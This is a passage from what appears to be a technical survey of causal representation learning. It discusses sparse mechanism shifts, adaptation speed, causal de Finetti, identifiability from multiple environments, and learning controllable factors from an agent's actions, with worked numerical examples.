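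Counting changes in mechanisms can also favour one set of latent variables over another. Suppose the small square's coordinates p and q are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The mixed variables u = p + q and v = p − q are then independent too, so independence alone can't distinguish the two codes. If the variance of p rises to 2 in a second environment, only P(p) changes in the original code. In the mixed code, the variances of u and v both rise from 2 to 3 and their covariance rises from 0 to 1, so P(u) and P(v | u) both change.

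Schölkopf and colleagues present the hypothesis as a consequence of the ICM principle, but I don't think independence is enough to give sparsity. Suppose a system has ten mechanisms, and each changes between two environments with the same probability, regardless of the others. On average, one mechanism changes if that probability is 0.1 and nine change if it is 0.9, but the mechanisms are equally independent in both cases. The principle implies only that changing one mechanism does not force the others to change. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) explicitly assumes more than independent shifts, adding that each mechanism has a probability below one half of differing between two environments.

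### Experts that compete for images

*Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, by Giambattista Parascandolo and colleagues, studies the extreme case of sparsity, in which exactly one mechanism acts on each image. The learner receives one collection of ordinary handwritten digits and another of different digits, each altered by one of several unknown transformations. It has neither labels for the transformations nor the original versions of the altered digits.

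Several networks, called experts, learn to undo the transformations. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish ordinary digits from the experts' outputs. Every expert processes each transformed digit, and the discriminator scores the results. Only the expert with the highest score then trains on that digit. An expert that happens to be slightly better at removing noise therefore trains on noisy digits, improves on them and scores highest on more of them. Since the transformations share no information, training on one should not help with another, and the experts should end up specializing in different transformations.

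The experiment used ten transformations: four-pixel shifts in eight directions, inverted contrast and added noise. In seven out of ten runs, each of the ten experts specialised in a single transformation. In the other three, one expert took on two transformations and another took on none. A standard classifier recognised 40% of the transformed digits, compared with about 99% of the originals. After the experts had processed the transformed digits, the classifier's accuracy rose to close to 99%.

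The experts also worked on images unlike those they had trained on. Each expert applied the same correction to letters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets, as it did to digits. Applying three experts one after another restored letters that had been shifted, inverted and made noisy, although the researchers had to choose which experts to apply. These results support the idea that a separate mechanism can be reused when its inputs change.

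Specialisation depended on the experts' starting weights, however. The researchers first trained every expert to copy its input. When they started from random weights instead, only one run in ten gave arguably good results, because an expert that improved early could win many kinds of image before the others improved. Having too many experts did less harm than having too few. With sixteen experts, several never won an image and could be removed, but with six, the classifier's accuracy stayed at or below 72%.

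The experts learn transformations, which are not quite the same as factors. Two coordinates can describe all eight shifts, but the method assigns each direction its own expert because each direction appears in the data as a separate transformation. The method also relies on each training image having gone through only one change. Parascandolo and colleagues leave mechanisms that act together, such as lighting and position in a portrait, to future work.

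### Speed of adaptation

If the causal factorisation has fewer terms to update after a change, a model that uses it might learn the new environment faster. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training signal. They expected changes to be sparse because agents find it hard to influence many variables at a time.

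The basic experiment has two variables, A and B, each with ten possible values, where A causes B. One model stores P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stores P(B) and P(A | B). After training on plenty of data from one environment, the two fit equally well. Then the distribution of A changes. The causal model has to relearn only P(A), which has 9 free parameters, while the other model has to relearn both of its terms, which have 99 in total. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually closed, so a short period of adaptation is better evidence of the causal direction than a long one.

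To learn the direction, Bengio and colleagues use a number γ and treat σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) as the probability that A causes B. Let L_AB be the probability that the causal model gives to the new examples, multiplied up one step at a time as the model adapts, and let L_BA be the same for the other model. The meta-objective is

R = −log[σ(γ) L_AB + (1 − σ(γ)) L_BA],

and its derivative with respect to γ is

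σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L_AB − log L_BA.

Suppose γ starts at 0, so each direction has a probability of one half, and suppose the causal model's total log-probability is 2 higher than the other model's. The derivative is 0.5 − 0.881 = −0.381, so a step of gradient descent raises γ. Each new environment gives another such step. In the experiments, σ(γ) approached 1 within 500 environments for variables with either 10 or 100 values.

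The same signal can train an encoder. In a second experiment, the learner saw A and B only after a 45-degree rotation, and the encoder applied another rotation whose angle it had to learn. If the angle is wrong, both outputs mix A and B, and neither causal direction may have the advantage of a sparse change. Bengio and colleagues trained the angle together with γ for 1,000 rounds, shifting the mean of A in each. The angle settled on one of the two values that recover A and B, in one order or the other.

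This result is encouraging because A and B were dependent, and reconstruction alone could not have determined the angle. It is still a very small test, since the encoder had only one adjustable parameter and the observations were just a rotation of the true variables. The environments were also favourable, since the change affected the cause in all the two-variable experiments.

### When the causal model is not faster

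Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, examined what happens when the effect changes instead. They first point out that counting parameters does not explain the speed, because standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent do not depend on how many parameters need updating. What matters is δ, the squared distance between the parameters before the change and the best parameters after it. For variables with K possible values, the bound on the expected error after T steps is

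(δ/c + 4c)/(2√T),

where c sets the step size. The two models start with the same error, so the one with the smaller δ should adapt faster.

When the cause X changes, the causal model has a large advantage. Bayes' rule gives

log P(x | y) = log P(x) + log P(y | x) − log P(y).

For each y, the last term is the same for all x and only rescales the probabilities. The anticausal model therefore has to make the full change in log P(x) for each of the K values of y, and update P(y) as well, so its δ is at least K times that of the causal model.

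When an intervention sets the distribution of the effect Y regardless of X, the order can reverse, giving the anticausal model the smaller δ. This is clearest when X and Y were independent to begin with. The causal model stores a separate distribution of Y for each of the K values of X, and all K must change. The anticausal model already has the right P(X | Y) and only needs to update P(Y). Its δ is therefore K times smaller, even though the change affects just one term in either factorisation.

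Simulations with K = 20 agreed with this analysis. When the researchers drew all the initial distributions uniformly, as Bengio and colleagues had done, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause and the anticausal model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model was still faster on average when five changes of each kind were pooled. But when the researchers drew the distributions in a way that made them closer to deterministic, changes to the effect caused errors about ten times as large as changes to the cause did, and neither model was clearly better in the pooled comparison.

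A third kind of change altered the distribution of Y for only one value of X. Counting parameters suggests a K-fold advantage for the causal model, but the two distances were similar and the causal model was not significantly faster.

Le Priol and colleagues found another weakness in the original test. Drawing the initial distributions uniformly makes the effect's distribution more even than the cause's, because the effect's distribution averages over the cause's values. With ten values per variable, a rule that picks the variable with the more even distribution as the effect is wrong in only about one in a thousand cases. The causal direction could therefore be inferred from a single environment, so the success of the meta-objective did not show that changes between environments were needed to find it.

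I think these results are stronger evidence against using adaptation speed to measure sparsity than against the hypothesis itself. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) instead directly compares how much P(B | A) and P(A | B) change between environments, using each model's loss on the new data without any adaptation. Where a model changes may also be more informative than how fast it changes. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other structured models, but that their updates were concentrated in the modules that the intervention had changed.

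### Mechanisms as random parameters

Janzing and Schölkopf used Kolmogorov complexity to define independent mechanisms because a single fixed mechanism has no distribution. A mechanism can have a distribution across many environments, and Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022) use this in *Causal de Finetti* to state the ICM principle in ordinary statistical terms.

The starting point is a theorem of Bruno de Finetti about exchangeable sequences, in which the order of the observations carries no information. An infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes always behaves like tosses of a coin whose unknown bias θ is drawn once, with the tosses independent given θ. The tosses are not independent for an observer who doesn't know θ, since a run of heads suggests that the coin favours heads.

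Guo and colleagues extend this to pairs of a cause X and an effect Y. They add the condition that, once the first n causes are known, the next cause gives no information about the first n effects. The joint probability of N pairs then has the form

P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ Πₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ).

One hidden parameter, θ, determines the distribution of the cause, and another, ψ, determines the mechanism. The integral uses a separate distribution for each, so the two are statistically independent. "Mechanisms do not inform one another" then means that knowing an environment's θ does not help to guess its ψ. The proof covers variables with finitely many values, and Guo and colleagues expected the result to hold for continuous variables too.

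Two observations per environment can be enough to identify the causal direction. Suppose that 90% of weather stations are at high altitude in half of all countries, and 10% are in the rest. In every country, a high station is cold with probability 0.8 and a low one with probability 0.2. If we know that a station is high, the altitude of another station in the same country doesn't help us predict its temperature. But a cold station is high with probability 0.90 if a second station in its country is also cold, and only 0.64 if the second is warm, because the second reading is evidence about whether the country is mountainous. The other station is therefore irrelevant only when we predict in the causal direction, from altitude to temperature.

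Guo and colleagues tested this on simulated binary variables, with two observations from each environment. As the number of environments rose from 100 to 4,000, their method's accuracy at finding the causal direction converged to 100%. Larger graphs needed far more data, and the simulations used 10,000 environments for three variables and 100,000 for four. These numbers are impractical if an environment is a country or a hospital. A method that made better use of many observations per environment might need fewer environments, but Guo and colleagues left that problem open.

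### Recovering hidden variables from many environments

Causal de Finetti assumes that the causes and effects are observed. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to hidden ones. In the extended model, independent noises produce causal variables, which in turn produce the observation. Each mechanism has its own parameter, which is drawn anew for each environment. Leaving out the observation layer gives causal discovery, where the task is to find the arrows between observed variables. Leaving out the causal layer gives independent component analysis, where the latent variables do not affect one another. Data from a single fixed distribution are the special case in which every parameter is constant.

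Reizinger and colleagues prove that the causal direction between two visible variables is identifiable even if only one of the two parameters varies. The weather example is such a case, since the law relating altitude to temperature was the same in every country. If neither parameter varies, having multiple environments doesn't help identify the direction.

The main example for hidden variables is time-contrastive learning, a 2016 method that uses recordings divided into segments. The latents are independent within each segment, their distributions differ between segments, and the generator stays the same. With d latents, the method needs at least d + 1 segments whose differences span all d directions. Suppose two latents have the parameters (1, 1) in one segment. Adding segments with (2, 2) and (3, 3) would not satisfy this condition, because both latents always change by the same amount.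 Adding segments with (2, 3) and (3, 2) would satisfy it, even though both latents change every time. Identifying latents from several environments can therefore require varied changes without requiring sparse ones.

The researchers also show that the variation can be in the generator instead of the latents, as long as it amounts to rescaling each latent separately. In their brain-scan example, the latents vary when patients have different conditions, while the generator varies when one patient's condition is recorded with different diagnostic methods. They also reduce the number of environments needed. Under strong assumptions, d + 1 suitable interventions can identify the noises, the d causal variables and the graph together, where separate methods would need 2d + 1.

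Such conditions are usually either met or not met, so environments can meet them and still differ too little to be useful in practice. For example, segments with parameters (2, 2) and (3, 3.01) technically vary enough, but telling the latents apart would take an enormous amount of data. Reizinger and colleagues note that most identifiability theorems assume unlimited samples and give little guidance on how different the environments need to be.

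The theorems also require the causal graph to be the same in all environments, and the learner usually has to know which environment each observation came from. Causal de Finetti further assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that θ and ψ are independent across environments. This last assumption could fail for weather stations if people in hot countries build their towns higher up, where temperatures are more pleasant.

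### Are real changes sparse?

Recent methods often assume sparse changes instead of testing for them. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyses social surveys, gives each mechanism a low prior probability of changing in a new domain. This prior may be sensible when data are limited, but it lowers the estimated number of changes, so a low estimate would be weak evidence that changes are sparse.

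A test of whether changes are sparse needs to obtain the variables and the causal graph without assuming sparsity. Otherwise it could find few changes only because it selected the description with the fewest. It should also count the changes in other factorisations of the data, since sparse changes are a useful guide only if the causal factorisation has fewer of them than the others. Reizinger and colleagues describe such a score, from Perry and colleagues (2022), which counts how many conditional distributions change and is lowest for the true graph.

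The count depends on the amount of data. Suppose the true slope of temperature on altitude differs by 3% between two countries that both have the altitude variance of the first country in the table. With 100 stations in each, the standard error of the difference is about 8% of the slope, so the mechanism would appear unchanged. With 100,000 stations in each, the standard error is about 0.3%, and the change would be clear. With enough data, nearly every real mechanism may turn out to differ slightly, so a test has to measure the size of each change. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) does this by swapping mechanisms between two environments and averaging the effect of each swap over different combinations of the other mechanisms.

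The rule for deciding how many mechanisms changed also needs checking on data where that number is known. In simulations with ten environments, *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) found that choosing the best-fitting model sometimes gave more distinct mechanisms than there really were. Adding a penalty for model length favoured fewer mechanisms, so the choice of penalty can affect how sparse the changes seem.

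Hidden variables can make sparse changes look dense. If a country moves its weather stations south and nobody records latitude, only one mechanism changes, but both the distribution of altitudes and the relation between altitude and temperature may appear to shift. Selective data collection can have a similar effect. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* distinguishes changes in the underlying mechanisms from the changes that are visible once variables are hidden and data are selected. It treats repeated joint changes in variables as a sign of a hidden influence, assuming that the underlying changes are independent and sparse.

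Whether changes appear sparse also depends on the choice of environments. Biologists usually design interventions to target one feature at a time, so these experiments contain sparse changes by construction. Testing whether changes are sparse in general would require environments that nobody chose for their sparse changes, such as successive years of weather records from a fixed network of stations, with latitude and the other likely common causes measured.

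## Do actions identify the controllable factors?

An agent can change its environment and record when it did so, which means it doesn't have to find two countries or hospitals that differ in a few mechanisms. The 2017 papers on controllable factors relied on this advantage but did not prove that an agent's features would match the true factors. Later papers proved such matches by treating each action as an intervention that affects only a few latent variables. The proofs differ mainly in what the learner must know about each intervention.

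### Fewer arrows from actions to factors

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, consider a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. The learner receives a video of the scene and a record of the robot's commands, and the latent variables are the three objects' positions. A command directly affects only the robot's next position, though the robot may later run into the ball, and the ball may bounce off the tree. In a graph of these dependencies, each latent variable has an arrow from every action and every earlier latent variable that directly affects its next value. The learner fits the generator, the transitions and the graph together, with a penalty on the number of arrows.

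The actions that move the small square right and up have one arrow each in the code (p, q), but two each in the mixed code (u, v), where u = p + q and v = p − q. A learner that prefers fewer arrows will therefore choose p and q.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this preference makes the latent variables identifiable under several conditions. The training data has to include which action the agent took, but not which factors the action affects. Given the past, the latent variables at each moment must be independent of one another. The learned graph must have no more arrows than the true one, and the true pattern of arrows must single out every latent variable.

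The last condition does not require actions that affect only one factor. Suppose one switch changes a lamp's colour and brightness, another changes its colour and height, and a third changes its brightness and height. Each pair of switches isolates the one factor they share, which is colour for the first and second, brightness for the first and third, and height for the second and third.

The effects must also vary enough from one situation to another. An example in Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, shows what can otherwise go wrong. In a numerical version, two latent variables have the next values

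z₁′ = 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂ + a, z₂′ = 0.3z₁ + 0.5z₂,

plus independent Gaussian noise of equal size, where a is the action. This graph has five arrows. But the sum of the two variables evolves on its own, as 0.8 times the old sum plus a, and so does their difference, as 0.2 times the old difference plus a. The graph for the sum and the difference has only four arrows, so a preference for fewer arrows would select the wrong variables. The theorem excludes this case because the latent variables here influence one another in the same way in every state.

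The 2024 paper removes the earlier restriction to certain families of distributions, such as Gaussians with a fixed variance, and shows what the learner can recover when the arrows do not distinguish every factor. The learner is guaranteed to separate two factors completely if each responds to some action that does not affect the other. Suppose one control moves a lamp sideways and upwards at once, and another changes its colour. The learner then separates colour from position, but may still mix the two coordinates of position.

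Both versions assume that latent variables do not affect one another at the same moment. Lachapelle and colleagues consider this reasonable if the time between frames is short enough, since no cause acts faster than light. But cameras record frames much too slowly for that. When an agent moves a lamp, the shadow has already moved by the next frame, so a model with separate variables for lamp and shadow violates the assumption.

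The 2021 experiments used synthetic data with ten latent variables, 20 observed variables and, in the datasets with actions, ten actions. A variational autoencoder clearly outperformed the other methods when it had a suitable penalty on arrows, and did about as well as they did without it. Most of those methods learned variables from which a linear formula could predict the true ones, but the individual learned variables did not match individual true ones. The penalty therefore seems to have separated the variables, since access to the actions was not enough. The penalty also helped, though less, on the datasets that violated one of the assumptions, except for one without actions whose transitions varied too little.

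Lachapelle and colleagues describe their theory as, loosely speaking, a formal justification for the approach of Thomas and colleagues. The connection is loose because the theorem concerns models whose causal graphs have few arrows, whereas Thomas and colleagues train policies to be selective.

### Observations before and after a change

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, avoid assumptions about how the latent variables depend on one another. Their learner compares observations from just before and just after a change. Perturbation k adds the same unknown vector δₖ to the latent variables of every scene, which turns the observation x into x̃ₖ. The learner guesses a vector δ′ₖ for each perturbation and trains the encoder so that

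f(x̃ₖ) = f(x) + δ′ₖ.

If the perturbations and the guesses both span every direction, and a smoothness condition holds, the encoder recovers the latent variables up to a linear map and a shift, ẑ = Az + c. Subtracting the code before the change from the code after it gives Aδₖ = δ′ₖ. If δₖ changes only latent variable j, then Aδₖ is a multiple of column j of A, so if the guess δ′ₖ has a single non-zero entry, that column does too. When this holds for every column, A can only reorder and rescale the latent variables. For the small square, the mixed code would need the guesses (1, 1) for a step right and (1, −1) for a step up, which aren't allowed because each has two non-zero entries.

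Identifying the latent variables requires knowing that each perturbation changes only one of them, and which observations share a perturbation. It does not require knowing which variable changes or by how much. If the learner's guessed perturbations can change several variables at once, those variables may stay mixed in blocks. Perturbations that actually change several variables can still be useful if the blocks they change overlap. For example, if two blocks share exactly one variable, that variable is identifiable.

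The most demanding assumption is that a perturbation has the same effect in every scene. A push that moves a ball ten centimetres in the middle of a table will not move it that far when it rests against a wall. The theorem also covers only the immediate change, so it does not apply to a later frame in which the ball has rolled off the table.

In the same year, Johann Brehmer and colleagues also studied data from before and after interventions. According to Ahuja and colleagues, Brehmer's group proved identifiability for structural causal models whose variables are a smooth, invertible function of the noise variables. In such a model, intervening on one variable can change others. For example, moving a weather station to a higher altitude also cools it. The difference between the codes before and after an intervention therefore need not be sparse, even if the intervention changed only one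 mechanism.

Whether an action affects a factor often depends on the situation. For example, a robot arm moves a cup only if the arm touches it. In 2023, Phillip Lippe and colleagues designed BISCUIT for such cases, a method that learns from videos of an agent at work. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the method assumes that each factor has an unknown yes-or-no variable for whether the agent is interacting with it. A network predicts these variables from the action and the previous frame.

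The guarantee requires each factor to have its own pattern of interactions, and at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions for n factors. Ten factors need five actions, and 100 need eight. A small number of actions can be enough because an action may affect many factors, and k yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ patterns.

| Approach | What the learner must know | Main restriction on the interventions |
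|---|---|---|
| Mechanism sparsity | Which action the agent took | Effects vary enough, and their pattern singles out each factor |
| Sparse perturbations | Which observations share a scene or a perturbation, and how many factors each perturbation changes | Each perturbation has the same effect in every scene |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Which observations come from before and after an intervention | The factors follow a structural causal model |
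| Binary interactions | Which action the agent took | Each factor has its own pattern of interactions |

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Suppose a desk lamp has one switch for power and another for colour, and both properties occasionally change on their own. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use this example to introduce Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), which compares what follows an action with what follows when the agent does nothing. Doing nothing counts as a special action, the no-op a₀. An action alters how some factors evolve, and the rest evolve as they would have done under the no-op:

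P(s′ | s, a) = Π P(s′ᵢ | s, a) × Π P(s′ⱼ | s, a₀),

where s and s′ are the factors before and after, i runs over the affected factors and j over the others.

The learner sees only the pictures x and x′, so ACF works with the ratio

r = P(x′ | x, a) / P(x′ | x, a₀).

The unaffected factors contribute the same terms to the numerator and denominator, so these terms cancel. The term that converts a density over factors into a density over images also cancels, because it depends on x′ but not on the action. If the action affects only factor i, the ratio reduces to P(s′ᵢ | s, a) / P(s′ᵢ | s, a₀).

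For example, let the lamp be off. Left alone, it comes on with probability 0.05 and changes colour with probability 0.1. Pressing the power switch raises the first probability to 0.95 and leaves the second as it was. The lamp then comes on in a new colour with probability 0.095, compared with 0.005 under the no-op, a ratio of 19. It comes on in the old colour with probability 0.855 instead of 0.045, which is also a ratio of 19. The ratio depends on the power and not on the colour. (The theory concerns continuous factors, but the cancellation works in the same way.)

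ACF estimates such ratios with neural networks. An encoder computes latent variables z, and a separate function E(z′ᵢ, a, z) scores how likely each one's next value is. The logarithm of the ratio is then

log r = Σᵢ [E(z′ᵢ, a, z) − E(z′ᵢ, a₀, z)].

Training combines four losses:

- The forward loss rewards the model for picking the true next state out of a batch of alternatives.
- The inverse loss rewards it for working out the action from the states before and after.
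- The ratio loss trains one classifier per action to recognise the transitions that follow that action, with log r as the score.
- The policy loss trains an estimate of how often the agent chose each action in each state, which corrects the ratios for common and rare actions.

The forward and inverse losses preserve the information the agent needs to predict the effects of its actions, without reconstructing the image. Rotated latent variables can achieve equally low values of these losses, so the ratio loss is used to identify the right axes.

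The cancellation argument compares an action with the no-op alone, but the published ratio loss trains each classifier to distinguish its action from all the others, including the no-op. Suppose the agent uses the power switch, the colour switch and the no-op equally often, and the colour switch changes the colour with probability 0.95. Compared with the average of the other two actions, the power switch makes "on in the old colour" 36 times as likely but "on in a new colour" only 3.6 times as likely. The colour no longer cancels, so using it helps the power switch's classifier identify its action.

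### A theorem that assumes a sparse solution

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that each learned variable is an invertible function of one true factor if the following conditions hold:

- The encoder and the map from factors to pictures are smooth and invertible, and the possible factor values form one connected region.
- For every factor, some action makes it evolve differently enough from how it would under the no-op.
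- The learned scores match the true transition probabilities.
- For each action, the difference between its score and the no-op's score varies with at most one learned variable.

The last condition does most of the work. Let J be the Jacobian of the map from true factors to learned variables. By the chain rule, the gradients of the log ratio with respect to the two sets of variables satisfy

∇ log r (true factors) = Jᵀ ∇ log r (learned variables).

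The gradient on the left has one non-zero entry, because the action affects one factor. By the last condition, the gradient on the right also has one non-zero entry, say in position k. The product is then a multiple of row k of J, so that row has only one non-zero entry, and learned variable k depends on one factor. Every factor responds to some action, so the argument covers every row. Because the region is connected, the matching between factors and learned variables is the same throughout it.

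The condition therefore rules out the mixed code of the small square by assumption. This assumption is about the solution that training finds, not the environment. None of the four losses measures how many variables an action affects. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that the ratio loss leads to a sparse solution, because its classifiers compete to capture what is distinctive about each action. Lachapelle and colleagues also require the learned model to be sparse, but their training objective includes a penalty that promotes sparsity.

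### Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey

The tests used 32 × 32 pixel images from three simple games. In Taxi, the agent delivers a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid. In FourRooms, it turns and walks through a larger grid. In DoorKey, it must fetch a key and open a door. Each method was trained on 150,000 transitions with five random seeds. Networks were then trained to predict every true factor from every learned variable. One score averages the accuracy (R²) of these predictions over the best one-to-one matching of variables to factors, and a perfect score is 1. The other score measures leakage, which is how much the remaining variables reveal about the same factors.

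ACF did better than three baselines: the mechanism-sparsity method of Lachapelle and colleagues, a general contrastive method, and a method that uses forward and inverse prediction without trying to separate factors. It also did better on Taxi, where the passenger's position is hard to separate because the passenger moves only with the taxi.

FourRooms shows an advantage of comparing actions state by state. Moving forward changes the agent's horizontal position when it faces east and its vertical position when it faces north. Across all states, moving forward, backward, left or right can each change either coordinate. A single fixed graph therefore has arrows from the same actions to both coordinates, so the coordinates cannot be distinguished by their arrows. The mechanism-sparsity method assumes such a graph and had trouble converging. But in any one state, each move affects only one coordinate,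 which is enough for ACF.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also removed parts of the method on DoorKey, the hardest of the games. The table gives means and standard deviations over the five seeds.

| Version | Matched factors | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACF | 0.565 ± 0.042 | 0.250 ± 0.021 |
| No ratio loss | 0.508 ± 0.077 | 0.235 ± 0.035 |
| No inverse loss | 0.529 ± 0.027 | 0.192 ± 0.028 |
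| No policy loss | 0.463 ± 0.069 | 0.230 ± 0.054 |
| No forward loss | 0.199 ± 0.059 | 0.103 ± 0.034 |

The ratio is the method's central idea and the supposed source of its sparse solutions, but five seeds are too few to show that the ratio loss helps. Removing this loss lowers the matching score by 0.057, only about 1.4 standard errors. Leakage also falls slightly, which is an improvement, though this difference is even less certain. Reliably detecting a 0.057 difference in matching score would take around 20 seeds per version.

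The forward loss is essential, since the matching score drops sharply without it. Much of the benefit may come from giving each latent variable its own score function. The baseline with forward and inverse prediction factorised better when given separate score functions, reaching 0.486 without a ratio loss.

Even the full method scores well below perfect, partly because it cannot separate some of the factors in DoorKey. The game places the door at random at the start of each episode, and the door then stays where it is whatever the agent does. The probability of its position is therefore the same under every action and cancels from every ratio. The theorem does not cover the door's position either, because it requires an action for each factor. ACF did not recover the door's vertical coordinate. Training still favors keeping some information about the door, because that information helps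 to pick the true next state out of a batch from different episodes, but it can stay mixed with other factors. The mechanism-sparsity method partly recovered such factors because it also uses the arrows between latent variables, and a fixed position depends only on its own past value.

### Experiments that reveal fixed properties

In physics, an action often reveals a property without changing it, as weighing an object reveals its mass. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory for this case. The learner receives an observation x of a system and an action a, and must predict the outcome. A representation assigns to each action the latent variables needed to predict its outcome. It is minimal if it has no redundant variables and if each outcome determines the variables assigned to its action.

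For example, one experiment measures the gravitational force mg on an object with mass m, and another measures the electric force qE on its charge q. The pair (m, q) is a minimal representation. The pair (m, m + q) is not, because predicting the electric force would take both variables, and the single number measured in that experiment cannot determine both. If the electric force can be measured only together with the gravitational force, that joint experiment yields two numbers, and (m, m + q) is also minimal. A minimal representation then still has a separate variable for mass, but its other variable may mix charge with mass.

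The theorem generalises this example. For any set of actions, the latent variables that all of them use are the same in every minimal representation, up to an invertible function of those variables alone. If two actions have exactly one variable in common, every minimal representation separates that variable from the rest. The proof requires the possible latent values to form a convex region or meet a similar but weaker condition.

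The accompanying model, VAIR, is a variational autoencoder with two encoders. One takes the observation and sets the centre of the Gaussian, and the other takes the action and sets its width along each axis. The usual relative entropy term penalises low noise, so the model adds noise to every variable that it does not need for the current action. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues explain informally why this should lead to a minimal representation, but the theorem does not prove that training will find one.

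In an abstract test, one action's outcome depended on factors c₁ and c₂, and another's on c₂, c₃ and c₄. VAIR kept four of its six latent variables, one of which varied only with c₂. Over 20 runs, it separated c₂ from the other factors almost completely, and much better than four other autoencoders did. It did not separate the remaining factors well, which is consistent with the theorem.

In a simulated physics experiment, one action collided an object with a heavier one, and the other placed it in an electric field. The trajectory after the collision depends on the object's mass, m, while the trajectory in the field depends only on the ratio of its charge to its mass, q/m. VAIR therefore learned m and q/m instead of the more familiar m and q. When the researchers added a strong magnetic field, both trajectories depended on mass and charge, and the two learned variables became mixed. In a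 third test, on the states of two quantum bits, VAIR learned 15 variables, one for each type of measurement. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues note that other measurements would have produced a completely different representation.

### Controllable parts of world models

A world model is a network that predicts what an agent would observe after a series of actions. Two world models from 2026 have separate parts for what the agent controls, but only one of the papers tests whether the separation works.

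*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pretrained world model and re-encodes each video frame as four groups of variables, divided by whether the agent controls the content and whether it matters for the reward. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's latest action, but all four receive the whole frame, which already shows the result of that action. The training objective does not prevent the uncontrollable groups from encoding the agent's position. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate whether the controllable groups capture the action's effect.

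They did test the division by reward. When they changed only the background in two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original code. The average planning score over ten familiar tasks also rose from 0.175 to 0.199, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. A model with the same extra training but no groups scored 0.167, though on half as many episodes. The grouping may therefore have helped, but this comparison cannot show whether the division by control contributed.

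*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the separation between the agent and external objects. Each scene combines four trajectories of the agent with four trajectories of the other objects, which gives 16 videos. If the agent repeats its trajectory while the other objects move differently, the agent's code should stay the same. The interference score is the average change in a code when only the other part of the scene varies, divided by the average change when its own part varies. The table shows this score for one of the paper's two base models, before and after adding the proposed method.

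| Environment | Agent code, before | Agent code, after | Object code, before | Object code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (simple grid) | 0.510 | 0.129 | 1.212 | 0.149 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.028 | 0.017 | 30.583 | 10.721 |
| CARLA (driving) | 0.136 | 0.089 | 7.375 | 6.515 |

The separation works well on the grid, but in both driving simulators the code for external objects still responds far more to the agent's movements than to the objects it should describe. In MetaDrive, this may be partly because the view is centred on the agent's car, so every turn shifts all the other vehicles in the picture.

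These results do not show that actions alone reveal the controllable part, because Shi and colleagues trained their model on the same kind of combined videos, with labels for the state and motion of the agent and the objects. But the test does not depend on how a model was trained. Applying it to CausalDreamer would show whether the uncontrollable groups stay the same when only the agent's trajectory changes.

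## Do the two principles pick out the same factors?

The two principles seem to describe the same factors. If mechanisms do not influence one another, an agent should be able to change one without changing the rest, and whatever it changes is then a controllable factor. Schölkopf and colleagues list "separate intervenability" of causal variables as one consequence of the ICM principle. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023), in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, likewise read the principle as a form of modularity.

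Both principles involve changing one thing while leaving the rest unchanged, but "the rest" means something different in each. An intervention must leave the other mechanisms unchanged, but it may still change other variables through them. Weinberger and colleagues allow an intervention on one variable to influence others indirectly. A policy for a controllable factor, however, must leave the other factors roughly as they were. The two requirements therefore differ whenever one factor causes another.

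### A cause and its effect

The smallest example has two factors, where the first causes the second:

z₁ = u₁, z₂ = az₁ + u₂.

Suppose an agent has one action that pushes z₁ and another that pushes z₂, and the noises otherwise stay the same. Raising z₁ by 1 also changes z₂ by a. The selectivity of z₁, its share of the total change, is therefore

1/(1 + |a|),

which is 0.5 when a = 1. Pushing z₂ has no effect on z₁, so z₂ has a selectivity of 1.

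If the encoder outputs the noises instead, it computes u₂ as z₂ − az₁. Raising z₁ by 1 raises u₁ by 1 and leaves u₂ unchanged, because the extra a in z₂ cancels. Changing z₂ affects only u₂, so both noises have a selectivity of 1. With a = 1, the scores of the two policies add up to 1.5 for the causal variables and 2 for the noises. The noises score higher for every a other than zero, and reconstruction error does not favour either code because both contain the same information. For the weather stations, the agent would learn altitude and how much warmer a station is than expected for its altitude. These are the same noises that served to justify factorised priors.

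The size of the difference depends on the units. In the simplified weather example, temperature falls by 0.05 °C per metre, so altitude has a selectivity of 0.95 in metres, 0.02 in kilometres, and 0.54 if both variables have variance one. An encoder can learn any scale, so it can bring the causal variables' total arbitrarily close to 2 by shrinking the temperature coordinate. The noises still have the highest possible score, but training may stop at a code that scores almost as well. Rescaling doesn't raise the total for the small square's mixed code, which stays at 1 for moves along the axes.

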